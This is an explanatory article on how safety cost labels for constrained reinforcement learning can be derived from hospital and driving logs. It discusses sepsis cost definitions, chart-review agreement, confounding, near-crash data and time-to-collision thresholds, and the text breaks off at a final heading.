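# Where safety cost labels come from when no simulator provides them

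## What is a safety cost label, and what do logs hold instead?

A safety cost label is a number that records how much harm, or risk of harm, a past decision or sequence of decisions carried. Safe reinforcement learning uses these labels to train a program to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible while keeping harm within a limit. In most published experiments, the program acts in a computer simulation that supplies the label at every step. Hospital records, driving logs and content moderation queues don't include these labels. They contain what people or machines observed and did, and sometimes what happened as a result. Anyone who wants to train a safe decision rule from them has to produce the labels afterwards, and those labels may differ from the true safety cost.

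### The constrained decision problem

The usual formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process. At each step of a Markov decision process, the decision-maker observes a state s (such as a patient's vital signs), picks an action a (such as a dose) and receives a reward r(s, a). The next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule, possibly random, for picking actions. An episode is one complete run, such as a hospital stay or a drive.

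The constrained version adds a second number at each step, the cost c(s, a), and a budget d for its total. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, give the problem in its plainest form:

maximize E[Σ r(s, a)] subject to E[Σ c(s, a)] ≤ d

Here Σ sums over the steps of an episode, and E averages over the episodes the policy would produce. In their example, a robot earns reward for getting close to its destination and receives a cost of 1 for each collision. A policy trained under such a limit is called a constrained policy.

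Su, Peng and colleagues (2025) observe in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* that cost determines which policies are permissible and reward ranks them. An error in the reward leads to a worse policy, but an error in the cost can admit a policy that the budget should have excluded. Wang and Zhang (2026) note in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a budget on expected total cost limits only the average and does not guarantee safety throughout any one episode, so they set the budget to zero.

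Many algorithms handle the limit by turning it into a price. They maximize

E[Σ r] − λ(E[Σ c] − d)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the amount of reward that one unit of cost cancels. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and correcting the price. Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, use the correction λ ← max(0, λ + α(C − d)), in which C is the average cost in the latest batch of data and α is a step size. While cost exceeds the budget, the price rises. Once cost falls below the budget the price comes down again, though never below zero.

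### A worked example

Take an invented hospital with two treatments for one illness and a single decision per patient. Treatment A cures 50 patients in 100 and seriously harms 2. Treatment B cures 70 and harms 10. A cure counts as a reward of 1 and a serious harm as a cost of 1. If the policy gives B to a share p of the patients and A to the rest, then

expected reward = 0.50 + 0.20p
expected cost = 0.02 + 0.08p

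Suppose the budget is 0.05, or five harms per 100 patients. The cost condition then requires p ≤ 0.03/0.08 = 0.375. Reward grows with p, so the best policy uses the whole budget. It gives B to 37.5% of patients and A to the rest, which produces 57.5 cures per 100. A budget of 0.02 permits only A, a budget of 0.10 or more permits B for everyone, and no policy meets a budget below 0.02. These results assume that the harm rates are correct. If the records missed half of the harms from B, its apparent rate would be 0.05, and the original budget would seem to permit B for everyone.

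Moving a patient from A to B gains 0.20 cures and adds 0.08 harms, so A and B score equally when the multiplier λ, the number of cures that one harm cancels, is 0.20/0.08 = 2.5. If λ is lower, the best choice is B for everyone, and if it is higher, the best choice is A for everyone. At exactly 2.5 every mix scores the same, so even the correct λ does not single out the 37.5% mix. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains that, in general, the right multiplier converts cost into units of reward, but the best constrained policy may be one of infinitely many that score equally well under it. Most of the others exceed the budget or leave part of it unused. The post adds that randomizing can be hard to defend in practice because it raises questions of accountability.

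If the price correction starts at λ = 0 with α = 10 and ties go to B, the algorithm first chooses B for everyone. This exceeds the budget by 0.05, so the price rises by 0.5 a round, reaching 2.5 after five rounds and 3.0 after six. The algorithm then switches everyone to A, which puts the cost 0.03 below the budget, and the price falls by 0.3 a round until the algorithm switches back to B. The process settles into an eight-round cycle that uses B in three rounds, or exactly 37.5% of the time. The average over the rounds is therefore the right policy, although no single round is. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap in real algorithms, where the guarantees hold for a mixture of all the policies that training passed through, but practitioners usually deploy the last one. In the example, the last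 policy harms either 2 or 10 patients in 100, depending on when training stops.

### How benchmarks produce the cost

A simulator keeps the exact position, speed and contacts of every object, so a few lines of code can test a condition after each step and record the result. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a family of robot tasks in which the cost is 1 if the robot touches a pillar and 0 otherwise. The benchmark suite *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) assigns a cost of 1 whenever the robot hits a solid obstacle, exceeds a speed limit, leaves the permitted region or touches the ground with a forbidden limb. Some of its other costs are graded, such as one that grows as the robot rises above a set height. In *CRAX*, a policy counts as safe when its total cost stays below 25 per episode. Labels like these contain no error, because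 the coded rule defines the cost.

In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns from a fixed log and may not act during training. The standard safety benchmark for this setting comes from *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023). It holds more than 75,000 episodes from 38 simulated tasks, and each file has a "costs" entry alongside the observations, actions and rewards. In the driving tasks, the cost comes from collisions, leaving the road and speeding. The simulator recorded these costs when the episodes ran, so the learner does not need to query it.

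When a hospital or road log is recorded, no program with full knowledge of the situation computes a safety cost at each step, and nobody can go back later to take the measurement that would have revealed the danger. It also isn't obvious what such a program should compute. Haroon and Fleming (2026) note in *Certified Safety Curation* that existing methods require a cost at every step, that benchmarks provide it, and that the real difficulty is writing down the cost function. Gelo and colleagues add that having experts label every step is not feasible at scale.

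Both teams propose ways to manage with sparse labels, and both test them on simulated labelers. Haroon and Fleming use the benchmark's own cost function to assign labels. In their driving task, Gelo and colleagues use a program that marks the first moment a simulated car comes within 0.2 units of another vehicle. These results are evidence about what an algorithm can do with sparse labels, but not about whether clinicians or raters can supply accurate ones.

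### What real logs hold

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a fair example of an operational log, from a wireless network with drones. Each entry has a state, an action, a reward, the next state and an end marker. Safety appears only as a penalty included in the reward, and a learner cannot easily separate the two. The book also warns that most actions in production logs are cautious, because human operators or fixed rules chose them, and that the logging policy (the people or system whose decisions produced the log) may have changed over time. Dangerous actions are then rare, and identical entries from different months may reflect different practices. *SafeMIL* (2025) describes a similar hypothetical situation in driving, where someone has flagged a few drives for running red lights or getting close to other vehicles, and a large collection of drives has neither reward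 nor cost.

What a labeler can draw on instead is usually some combination of the following.

- Measurements that a written rule can score, such as a blood lactate level or the time left before two cars would collide. These are proxies: they stand in for the harm without being the harm.
- Recorded outcomes, such as a death, a readmission or a crash. They may come long after the decision that mattered, and often nothing in the record ties them to it.
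- Interventions, as when a nurse stops an infusion or a safety driver takes the wheel. A stop shows that somebody saw danger, but turning it into a cost for each earlier step is a separate problem.
- Complaints and reports from patients, other drivers or users. These exist only where somebody noticed the harm and took the trouble to write.
- Later review, in which a clinician, a paid rater or an AI model reads the record and gives a verdict. This is hindsight annotation, and the reviewer usually knows how the case ended.

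### Three things a label can mean

A label from these sources may record harm that happened, risk the decision-maker took at the time, or a rule the decision broke.

A recent case on California's freeways shows how the label for a single event can depend on whether it measures harm, rule-breaking or risk. On November 11, 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that cars had repeatedly driven into active work zones and that a video showed one trying to pass a police traffic break. Waymo said that no collisions or injuries resulted, according to Fortune's "Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans..." (November 2026). Suppose a labeler has to score the step at which a car entered a closed lane. The label is 0 if it measures harm and 1 if it records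 a broken rule. If it measures risk, it should be the probability that someone would have been hurt, which the labeler has little evidence to estimate. The department found "an imminent hazard to public safety", which means it judged the risk to be high, but that finding doesn't provide the number required for a budget. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) notes that judgments of safety are often subjective and vary between people.

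This choice is hard to see in benchmarks. The driving cost in the datasets of Liu and colleagues records collisions, which are harms, in the same column as speeding, which is a broken rule. Su and colleagues illustrate their method with a simulated car that incurs a penalty only above a speed of 10. The car incurs no penalty at 10 or well below it, yet Su and colleagues describe driving at 10 as riskier.

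A harm label h is 1 if harm followed a step and 0 if not, while a risk label q is the probability of harm given the state and action. Over many similar steps the average of h approaches q, so a budget on expected total cost is equivalent under either label, provided that q is correct. In practice, harm labels need more data. If a maneuver injures someone once in 1,000 times, a log with 500 instances has about a 61% chance of containing no injury, and harm labels would then make the maneuver look harmless. A risk label avoids this problem but depends on someone's estimate of q. Rule-breaking has no fixed relation to harm or risk, though it is often the easiest of the three to check.

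### Measuring how good the labels are

To find out how often labels are wrong, an analyst can have careful reviewers relabel a random sample of logged cases, called an audit sample, and treat their labels as the truth. The counts below are invented.

| | Truly harmful | Truly safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled harmful | 30 | 38 | 68 |
| Labeled safe | 20 | 912 | 932 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

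The missed-harm rate is the share of truly harmful cases labeled "safe", here 20/50, or 40%. The false-alarm rate is the share of truly safe cases labeled "harmful", here 38/950, or 4%. Because safe cases are much more common, false alarms still outnumber missed harms, and fewer than half of the 68 "harmful" labels are right. Both rates depend on what the truth column records. A "harmful" label on the Waymo step above is a false alarm if the column records injuries, but correct if it records broken rules.

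Raw agreement is a poor guide when harm is rare. In the table the labels match the truth in 942 cases out of 1,000, or 94.2%, but a labeler who called every case safe would reach 95%. Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two columns of verdicts were unrelated, their totals imply that both would be "harmful" in 0.068 × 0.05 of cases and both "safe" in 0.932 × 0.95, for a chance agreement of 0.889. Kappa is then (0.942 − 0.889)/(1 − 0.889), or about 0.48, and the labeler who calls everything safe gets 0. The formula treats the two sets of verdicts alike, so analysts mostly use it to compare two labelers when nobody knows the truth. It measures only agreement, so two reviewers who miss the same harms and agree on every other case have a kappa of 1.

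## How is harm labeled in clinical decision logs?

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is the usual test case for learning treatment policies from hospital records, because doctors revise the treatment many times during a stay and researchers can get the data. MIMIC-III, a database from a single US hospital, covers more than 40,000 intensive care admissions, with vital signs, laboratory results, drug doses, clinical notes and deaths in the hospital. The records don't include a safety cost, so computer scientists have mostly used formulas to calculate one from the measurements. Hospitals that want to know how often their care injures patients have nurses and doctors read the charts, which is much slower.

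### What a sepsis log holds

The learned policies usually control intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels to raise blood pressure. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (Liang, Pan and Xiong, 2026) divides the first 72 hours of 15,415 sepsis stays from MIMIC-III into 18 four-hour steps. At each step, the policy picks one of nine combinations of three fluid levels and three vasopressor levels. The reward is +1 if the patient is alive at the end of the logged period and −1 if not, so a death on the fifth day or after discharge counts as a survival.

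Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, also used four-hour windows, with 18,923 stays from the same database. They kept the doses continuous, so an action is a volume of fluid and the highest vasopressor dose in the window. Whether or not the doses are kept continuous, the data may show little sign of a patient's blood pressure collapsing and recovering within one window.

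There are also gaps between measurements. Nurses take vital signs routinely, but a laboratory value exists only if somebody ordered the test, and Liang and colleagues found that sicker patients have more tests and more notes. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that turns MIMIC-III records into simulated patients, fills the gaps by carrying the last value forward. Suppose a test finds a blood lactate of 4.2 at 8:00 and nobody repeats it until 20:00. The prepared data then show 4.2 for the whole period, and threshold labels computed from them would be based on the same test result for three steps.

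### Costs from physiological limits

In MedGym the cost is the number of clinical limits that the patient or the treatment violates at a decision point:

c(s, a) = 1[vasopressor dose ≥ v] + 1[lactate ≥ 4.0 mmol/L] + 1[SpO₂ ≤ 88%]

Each bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise, so the cost ranges from 0 to 3. Here v is a maximum dose and SpO₂ is the oxygen saturation of the blood. Wang and colleagues treat lactate as the main criterion because a high level suggests that blood is not reaching the tissues properly. They report safety as the share of time that a simulated patient's lactate stays below 4.0.

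Yan and colleagues, whose method is called OGSRL, set two limits. Oxygen saturation must be at least 92%, and urine output, a sign of working kidneys, must be at least 0.5 mL per kilogram of body weight per hour. Written as indicator costs, these would be

c₁(s, a) = 1[SpO₂ < 92%]
c₂(s, a) = 1[urine output < 0.5 mL/kg/hour]

Their formulation gives each cost its own budget. MedGym instead adds the costs into a single sum, so a policy can offset extra lactate violations by avoiding oxygen violations.

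The two definitions can label the same patient differently. At a saturation of 90%, the oxygen cost is 1 in OGSRL and 0 in MedGym. Within MedGym, the lactate limit is 4.0 for sepsis and 2.0 for acute hypotension, its second test case. All of these limits are proxies for harm, and a small change in one can relabel many steps if many patients have values close to it.

Such costs also often reflect the patient's condition more than the doctor's decision. A patient who arrives with a lactate of 6 incurs a cost at the first step whatever the doctor does. If enough patients arrive in that condition, no policy can bring the expected cost to zero, so any workable budget must allow for costs caused by illness rather than treatment.

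Safety violations don't have to be added up. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) requires a patient to stay inside a safe region for the entire treatment with at least a set probability. One brief exit makes the whole episode unsafe, and ten exits are no worse than one. Under a summed cost, a patient with ten exits would count ten times as much as a patient with one.

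A physiological limit is a poor check on the treatment itself, as an experiment by Yan and colleagues shows. They trained policies in a simulator that predicts a patient's next state from similar past cases. When the two limits were the only safeguard, the policy produced fewer unsafe readings than the clinicians had. But it almost never chose the same treatment as the clinicians, and its vasopressor dose changed about 12 times as much between windows as theirs did. The simulator had few similar cases for such treatment, so the healthy readings it predicted are weak evidence that the treatment was safe.

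To fix this, they added another cost, equal to 1 whenever the patient's state and the proposed action fall outside the region that the records cover well. The policy then matched the clinicians in 55% of decisions. Its estimated mortality was 1.4%, against 6.3% for standard care, though these figures come from simulated patients, not people who received the treatment. The extra cost needs no labeler, but it measures unfamiliarity, so it would not flag a harmful treatment that clinicians use often.

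### Costs from a treatment guideline

Liang and colleagues take their cost from written rules. It is 1 when an action breaks a rule based on the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, an international treatment guideline, and 0 otherwise. Their examples of violations are high-dose vasopressors before adequate fluids, and continued aggressive fluids after the patient has stabilized. They average the cost over the H steps of a stay and set the budget at 0.10:

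E[(1/H) Σ c(s, a)] ≤ 0.10

They compared clinicians with policies trained with and without this constraint. One pair of policies used only structured measurements, while the other used a fuller model of the patient that also took in clinical notes and the pattern of missing tests. The value column gives the reward each policy would earn, estimated from the log alone.

| Decision-maker | Guideline violations | Estimated value |
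|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 7.9% | 0.528 |
| Unconstrained policy, measurements only | 18.2% | 0.591 |
| Unconstrained policy, fuller patient model | 13.1% | 0.679 |
| Constrained policy, measurements only | 7.8% | 0.582 |
| Constrained policy, fuller patient model | 5.3% | 0.662 |

Policies trained for survival alone broke the rules much more often than the clinicians did. The constraint lowered the violation rate to the clinicians' level or below, with a small loss of estimated value. Over a full 18-step stay, a rate of 7.9% per step means about 1.4 violations, and 5.3% means about one.

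These rates are good evidence that the constraint changes what the policy recommends, but they are not counts of injured patients, because nobody received the treatments the policies chose. A clinician may also break a rule for a good reason, for example because a patient with a failing heart cannot tolerate more fluid, and the data may not include that reason. Liang and colleagues mention conversations and bedside assessments that never enter the record.

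To estimate harm from violations, an analyst needs the chance of harm from a step that breaks the rules and from a step that follows them. In an invented example where these are 3% and 2%, cutting violations from 7.9% to 5.3% of steps would lower harm from about 208 to 205 cases per 10,000 steps. But if clinicians break the rules mostly for good reasons, so that the chance of harm from a violation is only 1%, the same cut would raise harm from about 192 to 195 cases.

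### Why the strongest drugs look harmful

Estimating those chances from the log is hard because doctors give the strongest treatment to the sickest patients. Severity affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome, which statisticians call confounding. The following invented log has 1,000 patients, some of whom received a high dose of a vasopressor.

| | High dose | Deaths | No high dose | Deaths |
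|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe illness | 150 | 45 (30%) | 50 | 20 (40%) |
| Milder illness | 100 | 4 (4%) | 700 | 35 (5%) |
| All patients | 250 | 49 (19.6%) | 750 | 55 (7.3%) |

The drug lowers the death rate within each severity group, even though it seems to raise it from 7.3% to 19.6% in the bottom row. If treated and untreated patients differ only in severity, treating everyone would lead to 92 deaths and treating nobody would lead to 120. A cost model that used death as the label and ignored severity would assign the drug a high cost, so a constrained policy would withhold it from the severely ill patients who benefit most.

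Real records contain the same pattern. In MIMIC-IV, a later version of the database, Liang and colleagues found that patients whom staff monitored more intensively were more likely to die in the hospital. It is implausible that taking measurements caused these deaths, but a correlation between vasopressors and death is easier to mistake for causation because the drugs can do real harm.

Analysts can correct for severity only to the extent that the record contains it, for instance by comparing patients with similar laboratory values. They can't correct for what a doctor saw at the bedside and never wrote down. A second database of the same kind doesn't solve the problem either. Wang and colleagues point out that each patient's record contains only the outcome of the treatment the patient received, not the outcomes of the alternatives. They list trials, or other evidence from outside the records,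 among the things that could help.

Confounding can also enter through the formulas. The SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure, rates patients on higher vasopressor doses as sicker, which is reasonable when a doctor uses it to describe a patient. MedGym uses a version of this score as a negative reward, subtracts a further penalty for vasopressors, and includes the dose in its safety cost. A policy that gives less of the drug can therefore improve all three numbers before the patient responds, so part of a dose's apparent harm comes from the designers' assumptions. The simulator's initial equations also assume that vasopressors raise lactate, although a neural network then adjusts the equations to the data.

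The guideline cost avoids this problem because it depends on the action and the patient's state at the time, not on what happened next. For the same reason, it can't be used to check whether the guideline is right.

### How chart review works

Chart reviewers look for adverse events, trying to separate the effects of care from the effects of disease in each case. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* (Kannukene, Orrego and colleagues, 2023) defines an adverse event as unintended harm that comes from the delivery of health care and not from the progress of the illness. Under its protocol, an error that does no harm is not an adverse event. A sepsis treatment that broke the guideline but left the patient unharmed would therefore have a guideline cost of 1 and a chart-review label of 0.

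Review usually starts with a list of triggers, which are clues that something may have gone wrong. One widely used list, from the Harvard Medical Practice Study, has 18 triggers, and another, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, has 54. Typical triggers are unplanned transfers to intensive care, unplanned returns to the operating room and infections that began in the hospital.

A nurse or pharmacist then searches each chart for triggers. The Estonian protocol allows 20 minutes per chart. *The Harvard medical practice study trigger system performance in deceased patients* (Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues, 2019) describes a Maastricht hospital where charts with at least one trigger go to a committee of physicians and the rest are not reviewed further.

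The physicians decide whether an adverse event took place. In Maastricht, a specialist in the relevant field reads the chart and presents it at a weekly meeting of at least four committee members, who also consult the treating doctors. The committee then decides whether care caused harm, whether the harm could have been prevented, and whether it contributed to the death. The reviewers know that all of these patients died, which may influence their judgments. Other protocols also grade severity. In the Estonian protocol, physicians also rate preventability from 1 (completely avoidable) to 6 (completely unavoidable) and count grades 1 to 3 as preventable.

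The resulting label belongs to an event or a stay, not to a four-hour step. Sometimes there is no logged action to attach it to, because the harm came from an omission. Klopotowska, Wierenga and colleagues (2013), in *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients*, judged 83 drug-related harms preventable, and 19 of them came from undertreatment, such as a missing iron supplement after heavy blood loss.

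### How far reviewers agree

In several studies, clinicians judged the same cases independently or judged their own cases again. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* (Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues, 2018), the Maastricht committee reviewed 50 of its old cases again without access to its first verdicts. Klopotowska and colleagues had two teams, each with a physician and a pharmacist, review the charts of 25 older patients, and the first team repeated its review after a year. *Methods for evaluating adverse drug event preventability in emergency department patients* (Woo, Cragg and colleagues, 2018) started from 1,356 drug-related harms that clinicians had already identified, so it measures agreement only on preventability. The table gives kappa for each verdict.

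| Comparison | Sample | Harm occurred | Drug caused it | Preventable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klein and colleagues (2018), committee against itself | 50 records (23 events for preventability) | 0.64 | not reported | 0.32 |
| Same study, cases with a different lead reviewer | 19 records | 0.66 | not reported | 0.03 |
| Klopotowska and colleagues, one team a year apart | 25 patients | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
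| Same study, two different teams | 25 patients | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Woo and colleagues, pharmacist against physician | 1,356 events | not applicable | not applicable | 0.53 to 0.55 |

The Maastricht results fit the common view that reviewers agree fairly well on whether harm occurred and poorly on whether it was preventable. When a different specialist led the second review, agreement on preventability was no better than chance, although this figure is based on very few events. When the same specialist led both reviews, the study reports a kappa of 0.64 for preventability and a raw agreement of 57%. Kappa can't be higher than raw agreement, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

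The committee was consistent about contribution to death in 21 of 22 events (95%). That figure overstates its reliability, because the committee answered "yes" for every event in the second review, which makes kappa 0.

The study by Klopotowska and colleagues is the main exception to the common view, since its two review teams agreed poorly even on whether harm had occurred. The teams found 37 and 36 events, but only 29 were the same, so comparing the totals alone would have hidden the disagreement. The kappa was 0.24, though the sample was small and the 95% interval runs from slightly below zero to 0.53. Both teams consisted of senior specialists trained in the method. The patients were at least 65 years old and took five or more medicines when they arrived, which makes it hard to tell the effect of a drug from the effect of a disease. The same teams reached 0.85 on severity, which they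 rated on a published scale with explicit grades.

That contrast suggests that clear definitions might also help with the other verdicts. Klein and colleagues (2018) blame the low agreement on the lack of an accepted definition of preventability. But Woo and colleagues compared two definitions that rely on clinical judgment with a detailed algorithm of yes-or-no questions, and agreement between pharmacist and physician was practically the same under all three, which makes Klein's explanation less likely.

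The algorithm did change the labels, though, rating 45% of the events "definitely preventable", compared with 6% to 7% under the other two methods. One of its questions is about toxic drug levels or abnormal test results. If a patient on the blood thinner warfarin had an out-of-range clotting test, the algorithm therefore rated the event definitely preventable, even if a passing illness might have caused the change. The reviewers found this too rigid. Safety costs based on sepsis guidelines have the same weakness, because a fixed rule gives consistent answers whether or not it fits the patient.

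When training a policy, it is safest to assume that one team can label a log consistently but that another equally qualified team might label it quite differently. Discussion does not remove this difference, since Klopotowska and colleagues cite earlier work in which it improved agreement within a pair of reviewers but not between pairs.

### Why a sensitive screen produces so many false alarms

The first screen also has errors. In the 2019 study, Klein and colleagues had nurses screen 100 charts a second time. For 75 of the charts, the second screen agreed with the first on whether there was any trigger (kappa 0.50). Physicians then reviewed all the charts, including those without triggers. When the results were scaled up to all of the hospital's deaths over three years, the screen had a sensitivity of 92% (a missed-harm rate of 8%) and a specificity of 58% (a false-alarm rate of 42%). The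 missed-harm rate is uncertain because the physicians found only two adverse events among the 30 charts that had no trigger in either round.

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful, and it depends heavily on how common harm is:

precision = (sensitivity × harm rate) / (sensitivity × harm rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − harm rate))

A common estimate, according to Kannukene and colleagues, is that 10% of hospital stays involve an adverse event. At that rate, 1,000 stays would include 100 harmful ones. If the Maastricht error rates held, the screen would flag 92 of them and 378 of the 900 safe stays, for a precision of about 20%. If only 10 of the 1,000 stays were harmful, it would flag about 9 of them and 416 safe ones, and precision would fall to about 2%. Precision falls because there are 99 safe stays for every harmful one instead of 9, while the screen's error rates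 stay the same.

The problem is worse in sepsis logs if each step needs its own label, because most steps in a stay with an adverse event are not themselves harmful. At one harmful case in 100, a screen with 92% sensitivity needs a specificity of about 99% for half of its flags to be correct. This is why the physician's review follows the screen. Using the flags directly as cost labels would train the policy mostly on false alarms.

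Sensitivity also varies with the patients and the kind of harm. Klopotowska and colleagues had experts read every chart, whether or not it contained a trigger. Of the 118 drug-related harms they found, only 43 (36%) were linked to a trigger, and 35 of the other 75 were serious. Voluntary reporting by staff is even less sensitive. Kannukene and colleagues cite a review which found that it catches only about 4% of the adverse events that trigger-based review does.

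### Language models as readers of clinical notes

Reading is the slow part of chart review, so a language model could do the first screen by reading every note, looking for harms that no trigger covers, and passing the likely cases to a physician. The arithmetic above still applies. If one stay in 100 involved harm, only 16% of the stays flagged by a model with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity would involve harm.

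Notes contain information that the measurements lack. When Liang and colleagues added text to their patient model, its score for predicting death after the first 72 hours rose from 0.857 to 0.886, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model gave high weight to phrases such as "worsening hemodynamic instability", meaning failing circulation. But predicting that a patient will get worse is easier than labeling an adverse event, which requires judging whether care caused the harm. A model trained on deterioration would flag the sickest patients, so its labels would again confound severity of illness with harm from care.

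The availability of notes also varies. In Liang and colleagues' data, 94% of the steps in MIMIC-III had nursing notes. Their MIMIC-IV data had only radiology and microbiology reports, and a third database, eICU, had no text. Sicker patients also have more notes, so a language model has more chances to find harm in the patients who receive the strongest treatment.

A language model's labels are usually checked against a physician's verdict, but experts can disagree about whether harm occurred. In Klopotowska and colleagues, two expert teams had a kappa of 0.24 on that question. A model that reproduced one team's verdicts perfectly would also have a kappa of only 0.24 with the other team.

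## How is danger labeled in driving records?

A car with sensors can record its motion ten times a second, so driving logs have fewer gaps than hospital records, but they contain very few crashes. *SynSHRP2* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) puts the US rate of police-reported crashes in 2022 at 3.29 per million miles, or about one every 300,000 miles. A cost model trained only on crashes would therefore have very few examples of harm, so researchers also label near-crashes, moments when a driver or a braking system intervened, and paths that a rater considers dangerous.

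### Crashes, near-crashes and routine driving

The largest study of everyday driving comes from the second Strategic Highway Research Program, or SHRP 2. From 2010 to 2013, more than 3,000 people in six US states drove cars equipped with cameras, radar and motion sensors. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (Ali, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) reports a total of 34.5 million miles driven. *Harnessing Ambient Sensing & Naturalistic Driving Systems* (Wali and Khattak, 2020) lists 1,877 crashes, 6,881 near-crashes and 32,721 baselines, which are randomly chosen stretches of routine driving, usually about 20 seconds long. Other papers give slightly different counts.

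These figures imply about 54 crashes per million miles, roughly 16 times the police-reported rate. Most of the difference probably comes from minor collisions that nobody reported. *ScVLM* (Shi, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists 774 tire strikes separately from 1,063 crashes, so a label that gave every collision a cost of 1 would treat a tire strike like a serious crash. The study's annotations include four grades of crash severity, which a labeler could use as weights instead.

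Ali and colleagues describe a two-step process for finding the events. An algorithm searched the recordings for signs of trouble, such as harsh acceleration, swerves and activated safety systems. Trained reviewers then watched the video of each flagged moment, decided whether a crash or near-crash had taken place, and coded the drivers' actions and the road and weather conditions. The baselines were coded similarly.

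Even with near-crashes included, dangerous events are rare. The study recorded more than a million hours of driving, with about one crash or near-crash every 114 hours. These events make up 21% of the segments in the labeled set, but they would make up only about 1 in 20,000 if all of the driving were cut into 20-second segments. A cost model trained on the labeled set without reweighting would overestimate the average danger by a factor of more than 4,000, and few policies would then fit a sensible budget. Weighting each baseline by the roughly 5,500 segments it represents corrects this.

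The labels also depend on which driving is chosen as the normal baseline. Shi, Zeng and colleagues took their normal segments from earlier in the same trip as each event. If a driver was already following too closely by then, the normal segment contains the mistake, and a model trained on it learns to treat the mistake as safe.

### Dangers that nobody reacts to

Shi, Zeng and colleagues use "near-crash" to mean a situation "requiring evasive maneuvers to avoid a crash". In practice the maneuver has to be rapid, because the search for near-crashes starts from harsh motion.

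Suppose a car passes a cyclist with 30 centimeters to spare, and neither of them brakes or swerves. The algorithm would not flag the pass because there is no harsh motion. Even a reviewer who watched the video would not count it as a near-crash, because nobody made an evasive maneuver. The same goes for a driver who runs a red light at an empty junction or looks at a phone for four seconds on a clear road. A risk label for any of these would be well above zero. Video review can remove the search's false alarms, but it can't recover events that the search never flagged. The trigger lists used in chart review have the same weakness.

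The baselines are too small a sample to measure how often the search misses dangers as rare as crashes and near-crashes. Reviewers looked at them without waiting for a trigger, but they cover only about 180 hours in total. At the study's overall rate, a random sample of that length would contain one or two crashes or near-crashes.

With near-crash labels, it is also unclear which step should carry the cost. A driver who brakes hard for a child in the road has made a good decision, and putting the cost on the braking would teach a constrained policy to brake less. Wali and Khattak addressed a version of this problem by separating the driver's ordinary style from the evasive maneuver. They found that drivers sped up, slowed down and steered more erratically before crashes and near-crashes than in the baselines, both near schools and elsewhere. This is some reason to put the cost on earlier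 steps, although the algorithm had found the events partly by their harsh motion.

Near-crashes are a better proxy for crashes in some situations than in others. According to Ali and colleagues, turns at intersections account for 19.4% of the crashes in SHRP 2 but only 12.7% of the near-crashes. Given the counts above, there are roughly 2.4 near-crashes per crash at these turns and 4 elsewhere. A cost based only on near-crashes would therefore make these turns look safer, relative to other driving, than a cost based on crashes would.

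### Time to collision

A written rule can score every moment of a drive, including the ones that set off no alarm. The most common measure is time to collision, the time left before two road users would hit each other if they carried on as they are. For a car following another in the same lane, it is

time to collision = gap / (speed of the car behind − speed of the car ahead)

provided that the car behind is faster. If it is not, the two will never meet and the measure has no value. A car traveling at 20 meters per second, 15 meters behind one traveling at 10, has a time to collision of 15/10, or 1.5 seconds.

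To turn this into a cost, a labeler has to pick a threshold. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (Betschinske and Peters, 2025) simulates an automatic braking system with two thresholds taken from an early commercial product. The system brakes moderately when the time to collision falls below 1.6 seconds and as hard as possible when it falls below 0.6 seconds. The table uses both thresholds to assign cost labels to invented cases.

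| Situation | Time to collision | Cost at 1.6 s | Cost at 0.6 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m behind, closing at 10 m/s | 1.5 s | 1 | 0 |
| 5 m behind, closing at 10 m/s | 0.5 s | 1 | 1 |
| 5 m behind, both cars at 30 m/s | none | 0 | 0 |
| Cyclist passed with 30 cm to spare | none | 0 | 0 |

The car in the third row would have a sixth of a second to react if the car ahead stopped instantly, yet its cost is zero at any threshold. The time to collision also depends on how the cars are assumed to move. If the car ahead in the first row is braking at 4 meters per second squared, the time drops from 1.5 to about 1.2 seconds.

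Betschinske and Peters ran their system on drone recordings of real traffic in Germany. After they removed incomplete cases, 250 events remained in which the system would have braked, 210 with moderate braking and 40 with full braking. Moving the threshold from 1.6 to 0.6 seconds would therefore discard 84% of the events labeled dangerous. The system would have braked 169 times in 602 kilometers of driving at intersections, but not once in almost 36,000 kilometers on highways, where traffic flows evenly and short times to collision are rare. A cost based on this threshold would be zero for all of that highway driving, even though a crash at highway speed is likely to be much worse.

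### Was the braking necessary?

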